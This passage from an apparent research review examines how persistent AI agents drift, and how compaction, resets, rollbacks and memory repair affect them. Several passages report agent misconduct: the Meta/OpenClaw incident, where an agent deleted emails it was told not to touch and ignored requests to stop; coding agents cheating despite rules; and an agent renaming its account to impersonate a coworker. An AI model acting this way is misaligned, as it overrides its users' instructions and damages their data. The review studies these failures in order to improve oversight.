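All of these figures come from 847 simulated workflows. Rath modelled the systems on the behaviour of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and set the correct answers through the simulation's parameters. The abstract and methods section state that the work is a simulation, but the limitations section is confusing because it refers to data from "enterprise applications in financial services" and to observation periods of up to 18 months, which were also simulated.

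A simulation can show what follows from its assumptions, but not how often real agents drift. The finding that human interventions increased is also partly circular. Rath used the index to sort systems into stable and drifting groups, and a high rate of intervention lowers the index. Systems that needed more intervention were therefore more likely to end up in the drifting group.

The paper also reports that adding examples of an agent's early behaviour to its prompt reduced drift by 70.4%, but this result comes from the same simulation and should be treated with the same caution. The paper describes drift that speeds up over hundreds of interactions. The real agents in *No Reset* showed no steady decline on the phone tasks, although their sequences were much shorter.

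### What weeks of real use can show

Records of real use avoid the problem of invented data, but they usually lack a control. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) examined an AI companion that a small group of people used for about 32 days. The companion had two kinds of memory: a store of facts from past conversations, and a model of the user that it was supposed to refine over time.

The store kept all 253 of its facts, and participants gave the companion credit for remembering. But the user model discarded 73.6% of the observations it received, and its confidence in its conclusions never changed. Users could tell whether the companion remembered what they had told it but not whether it had failed to learn from it, so their satisfaction was poor evidence that the whole memory system worked. Most participants' sessions lasted less than five minutes, and the results might have been different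 with heavier use.

*RealCompanion* (2026) contains records of ten people who used one companion app for 36 to 120 days and exchanged 27,218 messages with it. Only 3.4% of the sampled user messages required information from before the recent conversation to answer. For those, the furthest message needed was typically more than 2,000 messages earlier.

This helps explain why poor memory can go unnoticed. If a companion needed older history for 3.4% of messages and failed on half of those, it would fail for this reason on only about 1.7% of all messages. These failures would barely lower an average score over all messages, even if they concerned the things a user cared about most. The need for memory also varied between people, and three of the ten had no sampled message that required older history.

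Too much memory caused a different problem, with models bringing up the past unnecessarily. The researchers replayed messages that needed nothing from the past. Models never brought it up when the context held no history, but they did 60.8% of the time when it held ten earlier messages chosen without regard to relevance. Labelling the same messages "retrieved memories" instead of earlier parts of the chat made models 10 to 14 points more likely to use them. How the harness presents an agent's past can therefore affect a reply, even if the content is irrelevant.

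Researchers can use long records like these to learn how often a situation arises in practice, how far back the relevant history lies, and what failures nobody thought to test for. The records alone can't show that an agent's past caused a later change, because over several weeks the user's requests change and the developer may update the model or the harness. Nobody can observe how the same user and agent would have interacted without their earlier conversations.

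Copying a real session makes a controlled comparison possible, as in the research on tone in coding sessions. Researchers could also copy an AI companion after three months of use, delete only the notes from a difficult week from one copy's memory, and then send both copies the same new messages.

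## When does clearing or shortening the context restore behaviour?

If an agent's history contains only a bad habit, its owner can start a new session. The choice is harder when the agent picks up the habit halfway through a useful job. Suppose the theatre's agent is moving 600 subscriber records into a new database. The manager tells it to check every address against the subscriber's original form and not to email anyone without approval. The agent discovers that the old files list some couples twice. Nearly all of the first 300 addresses are correct, so the agent starts skipping the check. By record 400, its history contains 100 examples of skipping it.

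### What each reset removes

The manager wants to remove the habit but keep the instructions, the discovery about couples and the finished records. The options differ in how much of that material they preserve.

| Option | What it removes | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| New session | The habit, the manager's instructions and the discovery | The system prompt and the database |
| New session with a handover note | Anything in the history that the note omits | The system prompt, the database and the note |
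| Compaction | Anything in the older history that the summary omits | The system prompt, the database, the summary and sometimes the latest turns |
| Dropping old turns | The manager's instructions and the careful early work | The system prompt, the database and the latest turns, in which the agent skips the check |
| Repeating the instructions | Nothing | Everything, including the habit |

Dropping old turns works badly in this case because it removes the good examples before the bad ones. None of the options fixes the 100 unchecked records, so the manager also has to tell the agent to go back and check them.

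Compaction amounts to an automatic handover note. The compaction prompt in *RECAP* (2026) instructs the model to "write a handoff summary for another agent that will resume the original task", including progress, decisions, constraints and next steps. The harness in that study also keeps the original task prompt and the latest action with its result. Other harnesses keep only the system prompt and the summary, so a rule from the user's first message is lost unless the summary repeats it. Terms also vary. *MEMENTO* (2026) uses "compaction" for keeping only the saved notes and "context folding" for also keeping the turns after the latest note.

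### Dropping the agent's own replies

Since the habit is in the agent's replies, the harness could remove those and keep the user's messages. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) tested this on real conversations with four models, including GPT-5.2, in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* Replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary often worked at least as well as keeping the full history, with about an eighth of the text. Keeping only the user's messages lowered quality slightly, and deleting the whole history lowered it substantially. About 36% of the users' later messages needed no history, which makes removing it look safer than it would be in the middle of a single long job.

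Huang and colleagues also looked for errors caused by the model's earlier replies, such as code that wrongly reused a setting from a different method. A judge model flagged such errors in 104 of GPT-5.2's 729 replies. For 96 of these, the researchers replaced the earlier replies with filler of the same length and had GPT-5.2 answer again. The error disappeared every time, so length alone had not caused it. Some of the errors would probably have disappeared on a second attempt with the original history too, so the result may overstate the effect of replacing it.

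Dropping replies fails when they contain information that the agent needs. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) tested this method on tau2-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents that use tools. Success fell to 0% for every model because the results of earlier tool calls were dropped along with the replies. The theatre's agent would likewise lose track of which records it had finished.

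### Who should write the handover note?

The same study tested a more careful kind of handover. A separate model, the analyzer, first reads only the user's messages and writes down what the task requires. It then compares the agent's work with those requirements. If it finds a problem, the harness restarts the conversation from the requirements and a restatement of the work that the analyzer judged correct.

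On programming tasks in which the user reveals the details gradually, this method raised accuracy from 15.8% to 64.4%. The researchers selected difficult cases and regenerated only the final reply, so the gain in ordinary use may be smaller. On tau2-bench, no version of the method beat keeping the full history.

The analyzer did much worse when it could see the agent's replies while writing the requirements. On two of three tasks, accuracy was then lower than when the conversation was left unchanged, and telling the analyzer to ignore the agent's reasoning did not eliminate the loss. A mistaken assumption in the history can therefore carry over into the requirements that were meant to remove it. Ordinary compaction has the same risk because the model that writes the summary has read the whole history.

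In the theatre, the instructions in the note should therefore come from the manager's own messages. The discovery about couples, however, exists only in the agent's work. The manager should check that the note includes it, because most of the correct facts that the researchers inserted into the agent's side of a conversation were lost in a reset.

### What the agent loses by forgetting

Losing its history can hurt an agent's performance far more than a bad habit does. Mehta and Datta tested Llama-3.1-70B agents on 30 household tasks. The agents succeeded in 56.7% of runs with their full history, but in 22.0% when the harness kept just the system prompt and the four latest messages.

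An earlier version of the study, *Plans Don't Persist* (2026), attributed this 34.7-point drop to removing the agent's plan, but the harness had also removed the agent's earlier observations and actions. Keeping the plan did not help. Success was 20.7% with the plan protected and 24.7% with occasional reminders of it. Mehta and Datta now say the drop can't be attributed to losing the plan. The agents may have needed ordinary details, such as which cupboards they had already searched.

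In *Pack Light, CarryOn*, Lu, McAuley and Zhang (2026) describe CarryOn, a harness that stores two kinds of information separately. The first is a record of finished work, including where to find it and when the agent can reuse it. The second, which they call execution context, contains current goals, constraints and unresolved problems, but not the raw history. They tested Claude Opus 4.7 on 40 long computer tasks, hiding each kind of information in turn.

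| What the agent received | Average partial score | Tasks fully completed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard setup, no added compression | 50.3% | 22.5% |
| Recent messages only | 37.4% | 15.0% |
| General summary | 44.9% | 15.0% |
| CarryOn | 55.9% | 22.5% |
| CarryOn without goals, constraints and open problems | 44.0% | 17.5% |
| CarryOn without the record of finished work | 44.6% | 25.0% |

Hiding either part lowered the partial score by about 11 or 12 points. Without the record of finished work, the agent also made 24% more model calls, because it had to recover or repeat earlier results. The differences in fully completed tasks are less informative, since each task counts for 2.5 points.

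The theatre's note therefore needs both a list of finished records and the manager's two instructions. With only the list, the agent could resume in the right place but would have no instruction to check addresses.

### Longer and shorter context windows

With a larger context window (the maximum amount of text a model can take in at once), the agent could avoid summaries. In *No Reset*, Froger and colleagues tested this by repeating their persistent coding sessions with a window of 1 million tokens instead of 200,000. The history grew to about 900,000 tokens. The table shows average success in persistent sessions minus average success in fresh ones.

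| Model | 200,000-token window | 1-million-token window |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.8 points | −7.1 points |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.2 points | −4.3 points |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | −6.1 points | −15.1 points |

All three models did worse with the larger window, so information lost in summaries was not the main cause of the decline. The experiment does not show whether the cause was the length of the history or something in it, such as old habits.

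Froger and colleagues also used the 200,000-token sessions to examine the effect of replacing the history with a summary. They compared how much text the agent produced in the two tasks just before each summary and in the two tasks after the task in which the summary occurred. They expressed each amount as a share of what the agent produced for the same tasks in fresh sessions.

| Model | Before the summary | After the summary | Share of the reduction that remained |
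|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% | 60% | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 78% | 94% | 27% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 29% | 46% | 76% |

The last column uses the same calculation as the hysteresis ratio. Effort partly recovered, but success did not clearly change. Some of the remaining reduction in effort may reflect useful knowledge of the project.

When Froger and colleagues cut the context window for the phone tasks to 32,000 tokens, frequent summaries became necessary even within single tasks, and success in fresh sessions fell by 2 to 12 points, depending on the model and the type of task. Two of the three models now wrote more in persistent sessions than in fresh ones, partly to regenerate what the summaries had discarded.

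Claude Opus 4.6 was an exception on information-finding tasks. With the small context window, it succeeded 88.4% of the time in persistent sessions and 82.8% in fresh ones, possibly because its saved scripts remained available after its context was summarized. A faulty script would remain available too.

Between these extremes, the timing of compaction may matter little. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, triggered it at points between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each scored about the same at every trigger point. The older GPT-5.3-Codex was more sensitive to timing. When reproducing research papers, it scored 0.38 with the earliest compaction and about 0.60 when compaction came at 260,000 tokens or later. Saving the complete history to a file that the agent could consult did not improve any model's results.

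### When a summary drops a rule

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, described an agent losing an instruction during compaction. Yue had asked an OpenClaw agent, a personal assistant running on a home computer, to suggest which emails in an inbox to archive or delete. The request ended "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked for weeks in a small test inbox. In the real one, Goldman (2026) reports in Fortune, the agent began deleting emails and Yue had to run to the computer. Yue explained in a post, quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, that the larger inbox had triggered compaction and the agent "lost my original instruction" in the process.

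That is Yue's diagnosis, and other causes may have contributed. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue had earlier deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, but might have missed one. The missing rule also can't explain why the agent ignored several new messages telling it to stop. Accounts of the damage also differ. Goldman writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes only an attempt to delete emails.

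In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation with an agent running on gpt-oss-120b. The agent deleted nothing in 100 sessions before compaction, but deleted emails in 30 of them afterwards, following a message that told it to continue but did not authorize any deletions. It deleted emails in 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary had kept the rule (8%) and in 28 of the 75 where the rule was missing (37%). Repeating the rule in the first message after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13, so it helped but did not fully restore the earlier behaviour.

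Wang and colleagues then inserted rules into long histories from chats, tool use and online research. On average, the summaries kept only 17% of these rules. Summaries of real coding sessions seem to keep more. In 44 sessions with human users, Salle and colleagues found that the next summary kept 81% of the users' instructions. Part of the gap may arise because Wang and colleagues built many of their histories by joining separate conversations, so an inserted rule had little connection with the text around it.

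In the real sessions, summaries dropped 6% of instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often tell from its files what it is building, but rarely that it must ask before sending an email.

Repeated compaction makes this worse, because each summary builds on the last. Salle and colleagues gave coding agents three rules against cheating. The first summary omitted an average of 0.9 rules, the tenth 1.9 and the thirtieth 2.7, even though the prompt explicitly asked for constraints. The later figures come only from runs long enough to need that many summaries. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.5 rules per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.7. The cheating that the researchers observed began before the first compaction, so the missing rules did not cause it.

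Keeping the rules in a separate list prevents most of the loss. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message and copy any lasting instruction into a list, which the harness added to the summary. The list preserved 90% to 95% of the rules. On test questions with two possible answers, the share of answers that followed the rules rose from about 54%, close to chance, to between 93% and 96%.

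### Do summaries preserve habits better than rules?

None of these studies directly tested whether an agent's routine survives a summary, but there is reason to expect it to. A model writes a summary to continue the work, and its current routine is part of the work. A summary such as "400 records entered, continue from 401" omits the address check, and the latest turns may still show the agent skipping it. Compaction also barely changed the tone that Ding and colleagues measured in coding sessions, and it only partly restored effort in *No Reset*.

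A summary removes most of the examples an agent would otherwise copy. One-sentence summaries often improved the replies in Huang and colleagues' chats. In Shnaidman's tests of withdrawn claims, a neutral summary usually led to full recovery.

Researchers could test this directly by teaching agents the same practice in two ways. One group would be told to check each address, and the other would see only examples of an agent checking. After compaction, the researchers would count how many agents in each group still checked. They could then repeat the test with a harmful practice, in case summaries tend to preserve whatever saves work.

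### When to remind an agent, and of what

Repeating the instructions is the easiest option and removes nothing useful, but it leaves the earlier unwanted behaviour in the context. In the tests where users revealed a task bit by bit, for example, a final recap recovered only about half of the lost performance.

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of reminding a model of its persona. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played a student with ADHD talking to a friend about school, across 1,200 conversations of 28 turns. Judge models regularly rated how strongly the student showed 18 symptoms, giving a total score from 0 to 54. The persona faded quickly without reminders, so the researchers tried three kinds: two sentences telling the model to remember its persona, the full description again, or new advice about the specific behaviours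 that had drifted. Some reminders came on a fixed schedule, and others came only when the score had moved by more than about 4 points.

| Reminder | Timing | Average score at the start | Average score at the end | Reduction in the rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Two sentences | Fixed | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Two sentences | After drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full description | Fixed | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
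| Full description | After drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific advice | After drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

Waiting for drift before sending a reminder had no clear overall advantage over a fixed schedule and did not reduce the number of reminders. The content of the reminders mattered more than their timing, and specific advice worked best by far. This comparison somewhat favours specific advice, though, because the model that wrote it saw the student's ratings on the same 18 symptoms that determined the final score.

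Each reminder stayed in the context for only one reply, and its effect was short-lived. When reminders gave the full description on a fixed schedule, the score rose by an average of 0.8 points between ratings if there was a reminder in between, and fell by an average of 5.2 points if there wasn't. The 5.2-point drop includes the early decline before any reminders, so it exaggerates the difference. Increasing the number of reminders from three to five helped only slightly.

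This suggests that telling the theatre's agent to "check the address on record 401 and every later record against the form" would work better than telling it to "remember your instructions". The manager may have to repeat the more specific instruction.

### Matching the reset to the problem

On this evidence, the manager's best choice is probably to start a new session with a note containing both instructions, the discovery about couples, and a list of finished records that marks the 100 unchecked ones. Other kinds of lingering influence need different remedies.

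| Lingering influence | What removes or reduces it | Cost | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes or style copied from earlier replies | Summarizing or dropping those replies | Drafts and tool results may disappear | Good for chat, but dropping replies failed completely in tool use |
| A wrong assumption made early in a task | A new session with a note drawn from the user's messages | Extra model calls, and correct findings may disappear | Moderate: large gains, mostly on cases chosen for their difficulty |
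| A false claim that the user has withdrawn | Deleting the messages that argued for it, including the mildest | Someone has to find them all | Moderate: consistent results, but only in small models |
| An old goal that the history still supports | Clearing the history and keeping the system prompt | The record of earlier decisions disappears, and old holdings still need correcting | Moderate: one simulation with models from 2024 |
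| Reduced effort in a long session | Compaction, partly | Rules may disappear unless a separate list preserves them | Moderate for effort, with no clear gain in success |
| A persona that fades during a conversation | Advice about the specific behaviours that have drifted | Constant monitoring and repeated reminders | Good for slowing the decline, but no reminder stopped it |
| A routine that relies on an outdated tool call | Reading back each result, without any reset | Two to three times as many model calls | Good, but only in small simulated services |
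| Faulty notes, scripts or unfinished work | Correcting or deleting the files, since no context reset reaches them | Useful work may disappear with the faults | Strong: agents with an empty history still did much worse when they inherited flawed files |

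## Can a persistent agent be rolled back to an earlier state?

Clearing an agent's context leaves its notes, scripts and files unchanged. If a fault has spread to those, the owner can try a rollback, which restores the agent's accumulated state to an earlier saved version, called a checkpoint.

### What a checkpoint must hold

A full checkpoint of the theatre's agent has six parts, all saved at the same moment. The table shows what can go wrong if the manager restores five to Monday's version but leaves the sixth at Friday's.

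| Part left at Friday's version | Possible result |
|---|---|
| System prompt and settings | The agent follows rules that the manager added after Monday |
| Conversation history and summaries | The agent counts work as finished that the rollback has removed |
| Stored memory | The agent reads Friday's notes and goes back to Friday's routine |
| Files and scheduled scripts | The agent redoes work that is already there, or a script it has no record of keeps running |
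| Tool versions | Monday's notes describe calls that the tools no longer accept |
| Weights | The agent responds differently to exactly the same text |

Tallam's revert experiment produced this kind of mixed state by restoring a self-description but keeping the memories. The manager may be unable to avoid a mixed state, because a provider can retire a model or update an outside service.

Some changes should survive a rollback. If a customer left the mailing list on Wednesday, or the manager took away the agent's access to refunds, restoring Monday's records would reverse those decisions. In their survey of always-on agents, Ding and colleagues list restoring a revoked permission as one of the dangers of recovery.

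### Rewinding files and context together

In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much a mixed state matters. Their system saves the agent's context and workspace files before each model response. When the agent decides it is stuck, it picks a checkpoint and writes a short note about what it learned from the failed attempt. The system restores both the context and the files, then adds the note to the context, so the rewound agent differs by design from the one at the checkpoint.

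The experiment ran GPT-5.4 on 82 long engineering tasks. Each time the agent submitted its work, a program checked the work against a hidden list of requirements and reported the first one that wasn't met. A run ended after five failures in a row on the same requirement.

| What the agent could rewind | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.2% |
| Context and files, with a note | 87.8% |
| Files only, with a note | 65.9% |
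| Context only, with a note | 43.9% |
| Context and files, without a note | 51.2% |

Rewinding only the agent's context was worse than never rewinding. The agent returned to an earlier point in the conversation, but its later edits were still in the files. Rewinding both the context and the files without a note also did harm, probably because the agent no longer had a record of its mistake and could repeat it.

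In one task, an agent running on GPT-5.4 mini repaired an astronomy library and then ran a command with the wrong setting, which overwrote six test files. When it carried on from there, it couldn't recreate the originals. When it started from scratch, it got the files back but lost its repairs, and it failed in all 26 attempts. Rewinding to just before the command kept the repairs and restored the files, and the agent finished the task.

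Most stuck agents did not recover, however, even when they could rewind. Zhuang and colleagues copied 50 runs that had already failed and had agents try again from each copy. Agents that continued from the failed state completed 4 of the tasks (8%), and agents that could rewind completed 15 (30%).

The 82 tasks also suited rewinding, because many involved commands that destroy information, and the agent learned from the checks when it had failed. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing benchmark, rewinding raised the success rate only from 78.7% to 83.1%.

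### Which checkpoint is early enough?

An agent's newest checkpoint may already contain the fault that a rollback is meant to remove. Wang, Wen and colleagues had a Claude model read the full records of 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems (*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 2026). The median fault entered 18% of the way through the run, and the median delay before a visible symptom was 67% of the run. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. An owner therefore can't rely on an agent to notice that it needs a rollback.

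Restoring the agent's own state to just before the fault would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In another 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again. These figures are a model's judgements, since nobody restored the runs. A restored agent might also choose differently by chance, or because it was given a note warning about the first attempt.

*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) uses a separate model to choose the checkpoint. That model's prompt includes a warning that a checkpoint with the same obstacle will lead to the same failure, and a count of how many times the agent has already returned to each checkpoint without success.

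### Effects that a rollback cannot reverse

Zhuang and colleagues' system restores only the workspace, so it can't undo network requests or changes to outside services. In one run that Wang and colleagues describe, an agent needed to ask a coworker named Alex Turner where a file was. It instead renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and waited 81 turns for a reply. Restoring the agent's earlier state would have ended the waiting but left the account with the wrong name.

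An effect like this needs a compensating action, which offsets the original one. Database engineers plan such actions in advance, in a pattern called a saga. For a theatre booking, the steps might be to reserve the seats, charge the card and email the ticket. If the email fails, the harness works backwards, refunding the card and then releasing the seats. Ding and colleagues describe a 2025 system by Chang and Geng that applies this pattern to groups of agents. Compensation doesn't restore the original situation, since another customer may have gone elsewhere while the seats were reserved.

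A rollback can also lead an agent to repeat an action. Suppose the agent refunds a customer at noon and the manager then restores the checkpoint from 11 o'clock. The agent finds the refund request unanswered and refunds the customer again. Ordinary software prevents this by attaching the same identifier to every retry. But Wang and colleagues point out that a model writes its request from scratch each time, so an identifier based on the original request may not match.

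The harness could instead keep a log of refunds outside the checkpoint, listed by booking number. When the agent asked for the second refund, the harness would return the result of the first without sending any money. Ding and colleagues cite work by Zheng and others that supports recording irreversible effects and replaying their results.

### One false note and its consequences

A rollback discards good work along with bad. If a fault began three weeks ago, the manager may prefer to repair only the problems it caused.

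Suppose that on Monday the agent misreads a message and saves a note that Saturday's matinee starts at 2 pm, when it actually starts at 3 pm. On Tuesday it uses the note to write a script that prints the time on new tickets every night. On Wednesday it works out from the same note that ushers should arrive at 1:15, and saves that as a second note. On Thursday it emails the ushers their arrival time.

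On Friday the manager deletes the first note. The script still prints the wrong time, the second note is still in memory, and the ushers still plan to come at 1:15. The agent could also recreate the deleted note from the time in the script.

Provenance records, which list what each item came from, would let the harness find the rest.

| Item | Made from | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| First note: matinee at 2 pm | A misread message | Replace it with 3 pm |
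| Ticket script | First note | Correct the time and reissue the tickets |
| Second note: ushers at 1:15 | First note | Change it to 2:15 |
| Email to ushers | Second note | Send a correction |

The harness starts with the first note, looks for items made from it, and finds the script and the second note. It then looks for items made from those and finds the email. The search stops when it finds nothing new.

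Existing memory systems are poor at carrying an update through to the entries that depend on it. Ding and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark by Jung and others in which the score was only 3% on tasks that tested this.

*MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) withdraws everything derived from a bad source before repairing any of it, so the agent can't use a faulty item in the meantime. It then rebuilds the items and returns each one to memory only after checking it and everything it depends on. With complete provenance records, no invalid memories stayed exposed to the agent, compared with 69.8% to 94.3% without this kind of repair. *PACMI* (2026) also traces these dependencies, but it can mark a memory as needing verification or as useful only for history instead of treating every affected memory as wrong.

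An item can be correct even if the agent used a false note to make it. For example, the agent might have read the wrong starting time while deciding that the matinee needs two ushers, but that number doesn't depend on the starting time. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026) limits repairs to items that the correction could affect. This meant rebuilding 44% to 57% fewer items, and agents stayed almost as accurate as they were with perfect knowledge of what needed repair.

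All of these methods depend on good provenance records. If the harness lists every note that was in the context, the records will link many unrelated items. If it instead relies on the model to list the notes it used, some may be left out.

### How TEPA revokes old entries

A memory can also be correct at first and become wrong later. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, store each memory as a key, which identifies the subject, and a value. In the theatre, the key might be "how to enter bookings" and the value "spreadsheet". TEPA counts the evidence that supports the value, s, and the evidence that conflicts with it, f, and estimates how reliable the entry is:

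q = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

TEPA revokes an entry if q falls below 0.3 after at least five observations, or if the recent success rate falls below 0.34 once at least three outcomes are available. A revoked entry moves to an archive that the agent doesn't normally search, and it can become active again if new evidence supports it.

The second rule is important for old habits. After thirty successful spreadsheet bookings, q is 31/32, or 0.97. Under the first rule alone, q would fall below 0.3 only after 72 conflicting observations. If the second rule uses the last three outcomes, two failures among them are enough.

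Zhou and colleagues tested this on sequences of 160 tasks in which the correct tool changed without notice. The table shows success during the 40 tasks of full reversal, when the old choice was wrong.

| Memory method | Success |
|---|---|
| Append-only: keep every entry active | 21% |
| Overwrite an entry after a new success | 21% |
| No memory | 31% |
| Clear memory after failures | 80% |
| TEPA | 95% |

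Outdated memory was worse than no memory. TEPA's remaining failures were mostly in the first few tasks after the change, before enough conflicting evidence had built up.

Overwriting did badly because this version saved only successful choices, so an agent that kept choosing the old tool never had a new value to save. In a separate test that gave DeepSeek-v4-Flash the new facts directly, overwriting and TEPA both scored 89%, while keeping everything scored 58%.

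The reversal test used a fixed program to make the choices, so it does not show how a language model would behave. TEPA also must identify entries about the same subject. When the researchers corrupted 20% of the keys, success fell from 95% to 78%.

In another test, where user preferences changed, a version of TEPA that tried out new memory entries before using them performed about as well overall as an agent with no memory. It removed the harm from outdated preferences, but the memory brought no clear benefit.

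### Should new notes replace old ones?

*When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) compared overwriting memories with accumulating them in agents running on GPT-4.1 mini. A user stated a fact in one session and revised it in another, and a later task required the latest version. The tests included customer support, IT operations and personal assistance.

| Memory | Success with updated facts |
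|---|---|
| Search of past sessions | 35–70% |
| Search combined with a fact store | 50–80% |
| Summary rewritten after each session | 70–100% |
| Fact store that overwrites old values | 75–100% |
| Full history in chronological order | 95–100% |

The agent did best with the full history, even though it contained every outdated value, so accumulation alone was not the problem. Search returned old and new values together without showing which was newer, and adding search to the fact store brought outdated values back. Even when the search results included the latest value, the agent used it in only 30 of 55 cases.

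Overwriting memory can also delete information that is still true. In *AMBER*, Savadikar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained agents running on Qwen 3.5 9B to use websites. One kind of agent rewrote its whole memory at every step, and the other could only add to it. The append-only agents completed 36.9% of tasks and the overwriting agents 32.8%. With a larger model, the gap was 2 percentage points, which is small compared with the variation between runs.

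The overwriting agents quickly lost the websites' error messages. Only 25.6% of runs still had the message in memory two steps after an error, and 0.8% did after five steps. When a website rejected an action, the overwriting agents repeated it six or more times in 15.4% of cases, compared with 3.3% for the append-only agents. Better training examples raised the overwriting agents' success rate to 35.6%, so a large part of their difficulty was learning what to keep.

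These results are compatible, because Mishra and Mishra's tasks required the current value of something that had changed, whereas Savadikar and colleagues' agents needed to remember what had happened during a single task. An agent that needs both could keep current values in active memory and dated copies of earlier values in an archive, much as TEPA does. The archive also makes rollback possible, because restoring an overwritten value requires a copy of it.

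### Checking memories against evidence

An archive is also useful if an agent can check its notes against it. The system in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* links each lesson to the record behind it and tells the agent to follow the links when a lesson lacks detail, conflicts with another lesson or comes from a failed run. Across eight sets of tasks, the average score was 79.5 without memory, 87.0 with the lessons alone and 90.2 with lessons and links. A judge model attributed 26 failures to wrong or misapplied lessons when the agent had no links, and 13 when it had them.

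However, the system never corrects or deletes a lesson, so the next agent to read a wrong one has to check it again. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes correcting the memory by regularly comparing it with a log that nobody can alter. For example, if repeated summaries turned "I like mild spicy food" into "loves very spicy food", the log would still contain the original words.

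If each rewrite adds an error of at most ε, the total error could reach 1,000ε after 1,000 rewrites. Comparing the memory with the log after every 50 rewrites would limit the total to about 50ε, plus any error the comparison leaves behind. The argument assumes the comparison works, and Lam and colleagues did no experiments.

The log would expose the theatre agent's misreading because it contains the original message, but it wouldn't help if the message itself had given the wrong time. Ding and colleagues point out that a log nobody can alter also makes it impossible to delete a customer's personal data on request.

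### When the agent's experience has changed the weights

If the theatre's software supplier trains the model on the agent's transcripts, there is no separate entry to revoke. Restoring a saved copy of the earlier weights undoes the training, including anything useful the model learned. The habit can still return through notes the agent wrote after the training, or through more training on the same transcripts.

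Without a saved copy, the supplier could try to reverse the habit with further training. A model with only two weights shows how this can appear to work while leaving something behind:

tendency to use the spreadsheet = w₁ × (individual customer) + w₂ × (request by email)

Each bracket is 1 if the description applies and 0 if it doesn't, and both weights start at 0. The supplier first trains the model to use the spreadsheet for emailed requests from individuals. Standard gradient descent raises both weights to 0.5. The supplier then trains it not to use the spreadsheet for individuals who book on the website, which returns w₁ to 0 but leaves w₂ at 0.5.

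| Request | Before training | After training | After corrective training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual, by email | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Individual, on the website | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| School, by email | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The hysteresis ratio is 0 for individuals on the website, where the model appears to have recovered, but 1 for schools that write by email. A real model has billions of weights, so the supplier can't test every kind of request.

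Researchers have found similar problems in machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of particular training data. Ding and colleagues cite 2025 work by Spohn and others in which rephrased prompts recovered a concept that a model had supposedly unlearned. They also cite a theoretical result by Yu and others that unlearning is path dependent when training has several stages, so the supplier would need to know the order of those stages to match a model that never saw the data.

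These studies concern deleted data, not an agent's working habits. A more direct test would be to train an agent on a week of faulty work, apply corrective training, and then compare it with the saved copy on requests unlike those in either round of training.

### How little research addresses recovery

Ding and colleagues classified 435 works related to always-on agents. Of these, 269 dealt with retrieving stored information and 200 with writing it, but only 27, or 6%, included any form of rollback. None reported how often recovery succeeded after an agent's state had become corrupted, or what resources it required.

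The survey is not a complete count of the field, but it included a specific search for work on rollback, so any omissions are probably not due to inattention. The 27 works cover three different abilities: restoring stored information, compensating for a half-finished task, and, most rarely, undoing an effect in the outside world.

Interest in rollback is growing. The share of works that included it rose from zero before 2025 to 9.5% in 2026. Zhuang and colleagues published their recovery rates two months after the survey. Their agents were stuck on a task, and a program alerted them to it. The theatre's manager might instead have to recover an agent whose notes had been wrong for weeks without anyone noticing.

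## Can agents be trained to use their past without being bound by it?

Resets and rollbacks change what an agent carries forward. Training could teach the model to keep using that material while checking the parts that may no longer hold.

### What isolated tasks leave out

Developers often train agents with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task several times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring responses more likely. Each attempt usually starts with an empty history, so the model doesn't encounter a script it wrote three tasks ago or an instruction that someone has since withdrawn, and its score doesn't depend on whether it checks them.

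Training on single tasks can even make a model rely more on its recent context. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (Liu, Lin et al., 2026) followed seven models as they learned to reproduce recorded actions. The models' attention gradually shifted from the task description to the latest observation. If a recorded agent has picked up a book and walked to a shelf, its next action is probably to put the book there, and a model can predict that without reading the task.

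The researchers then kept the history the same but changed the task to one for which the recorded action was wrong. In most settings, the models chose the old action more often as training went on. Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on Qwen3-4B, the only model they tested with it. Teaching a model to restate its task first did not solve the problem. In one case, Qwen3-8B correctly restated that two phones belonged in the safe, then put one in a drawer.

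### Practice with a long history

Froger and colleagues, who measured how agents perform over up to 40 tasks without a reset, also trained a model under those conditions. They call the method sequential reinforcement learning, and they applied it to Muse Glimmer-30B:

1. Human annotators wrote and checked 27,000 tasks for a simulated smartphone. The researchers arranged them into about 1,600 sequences.
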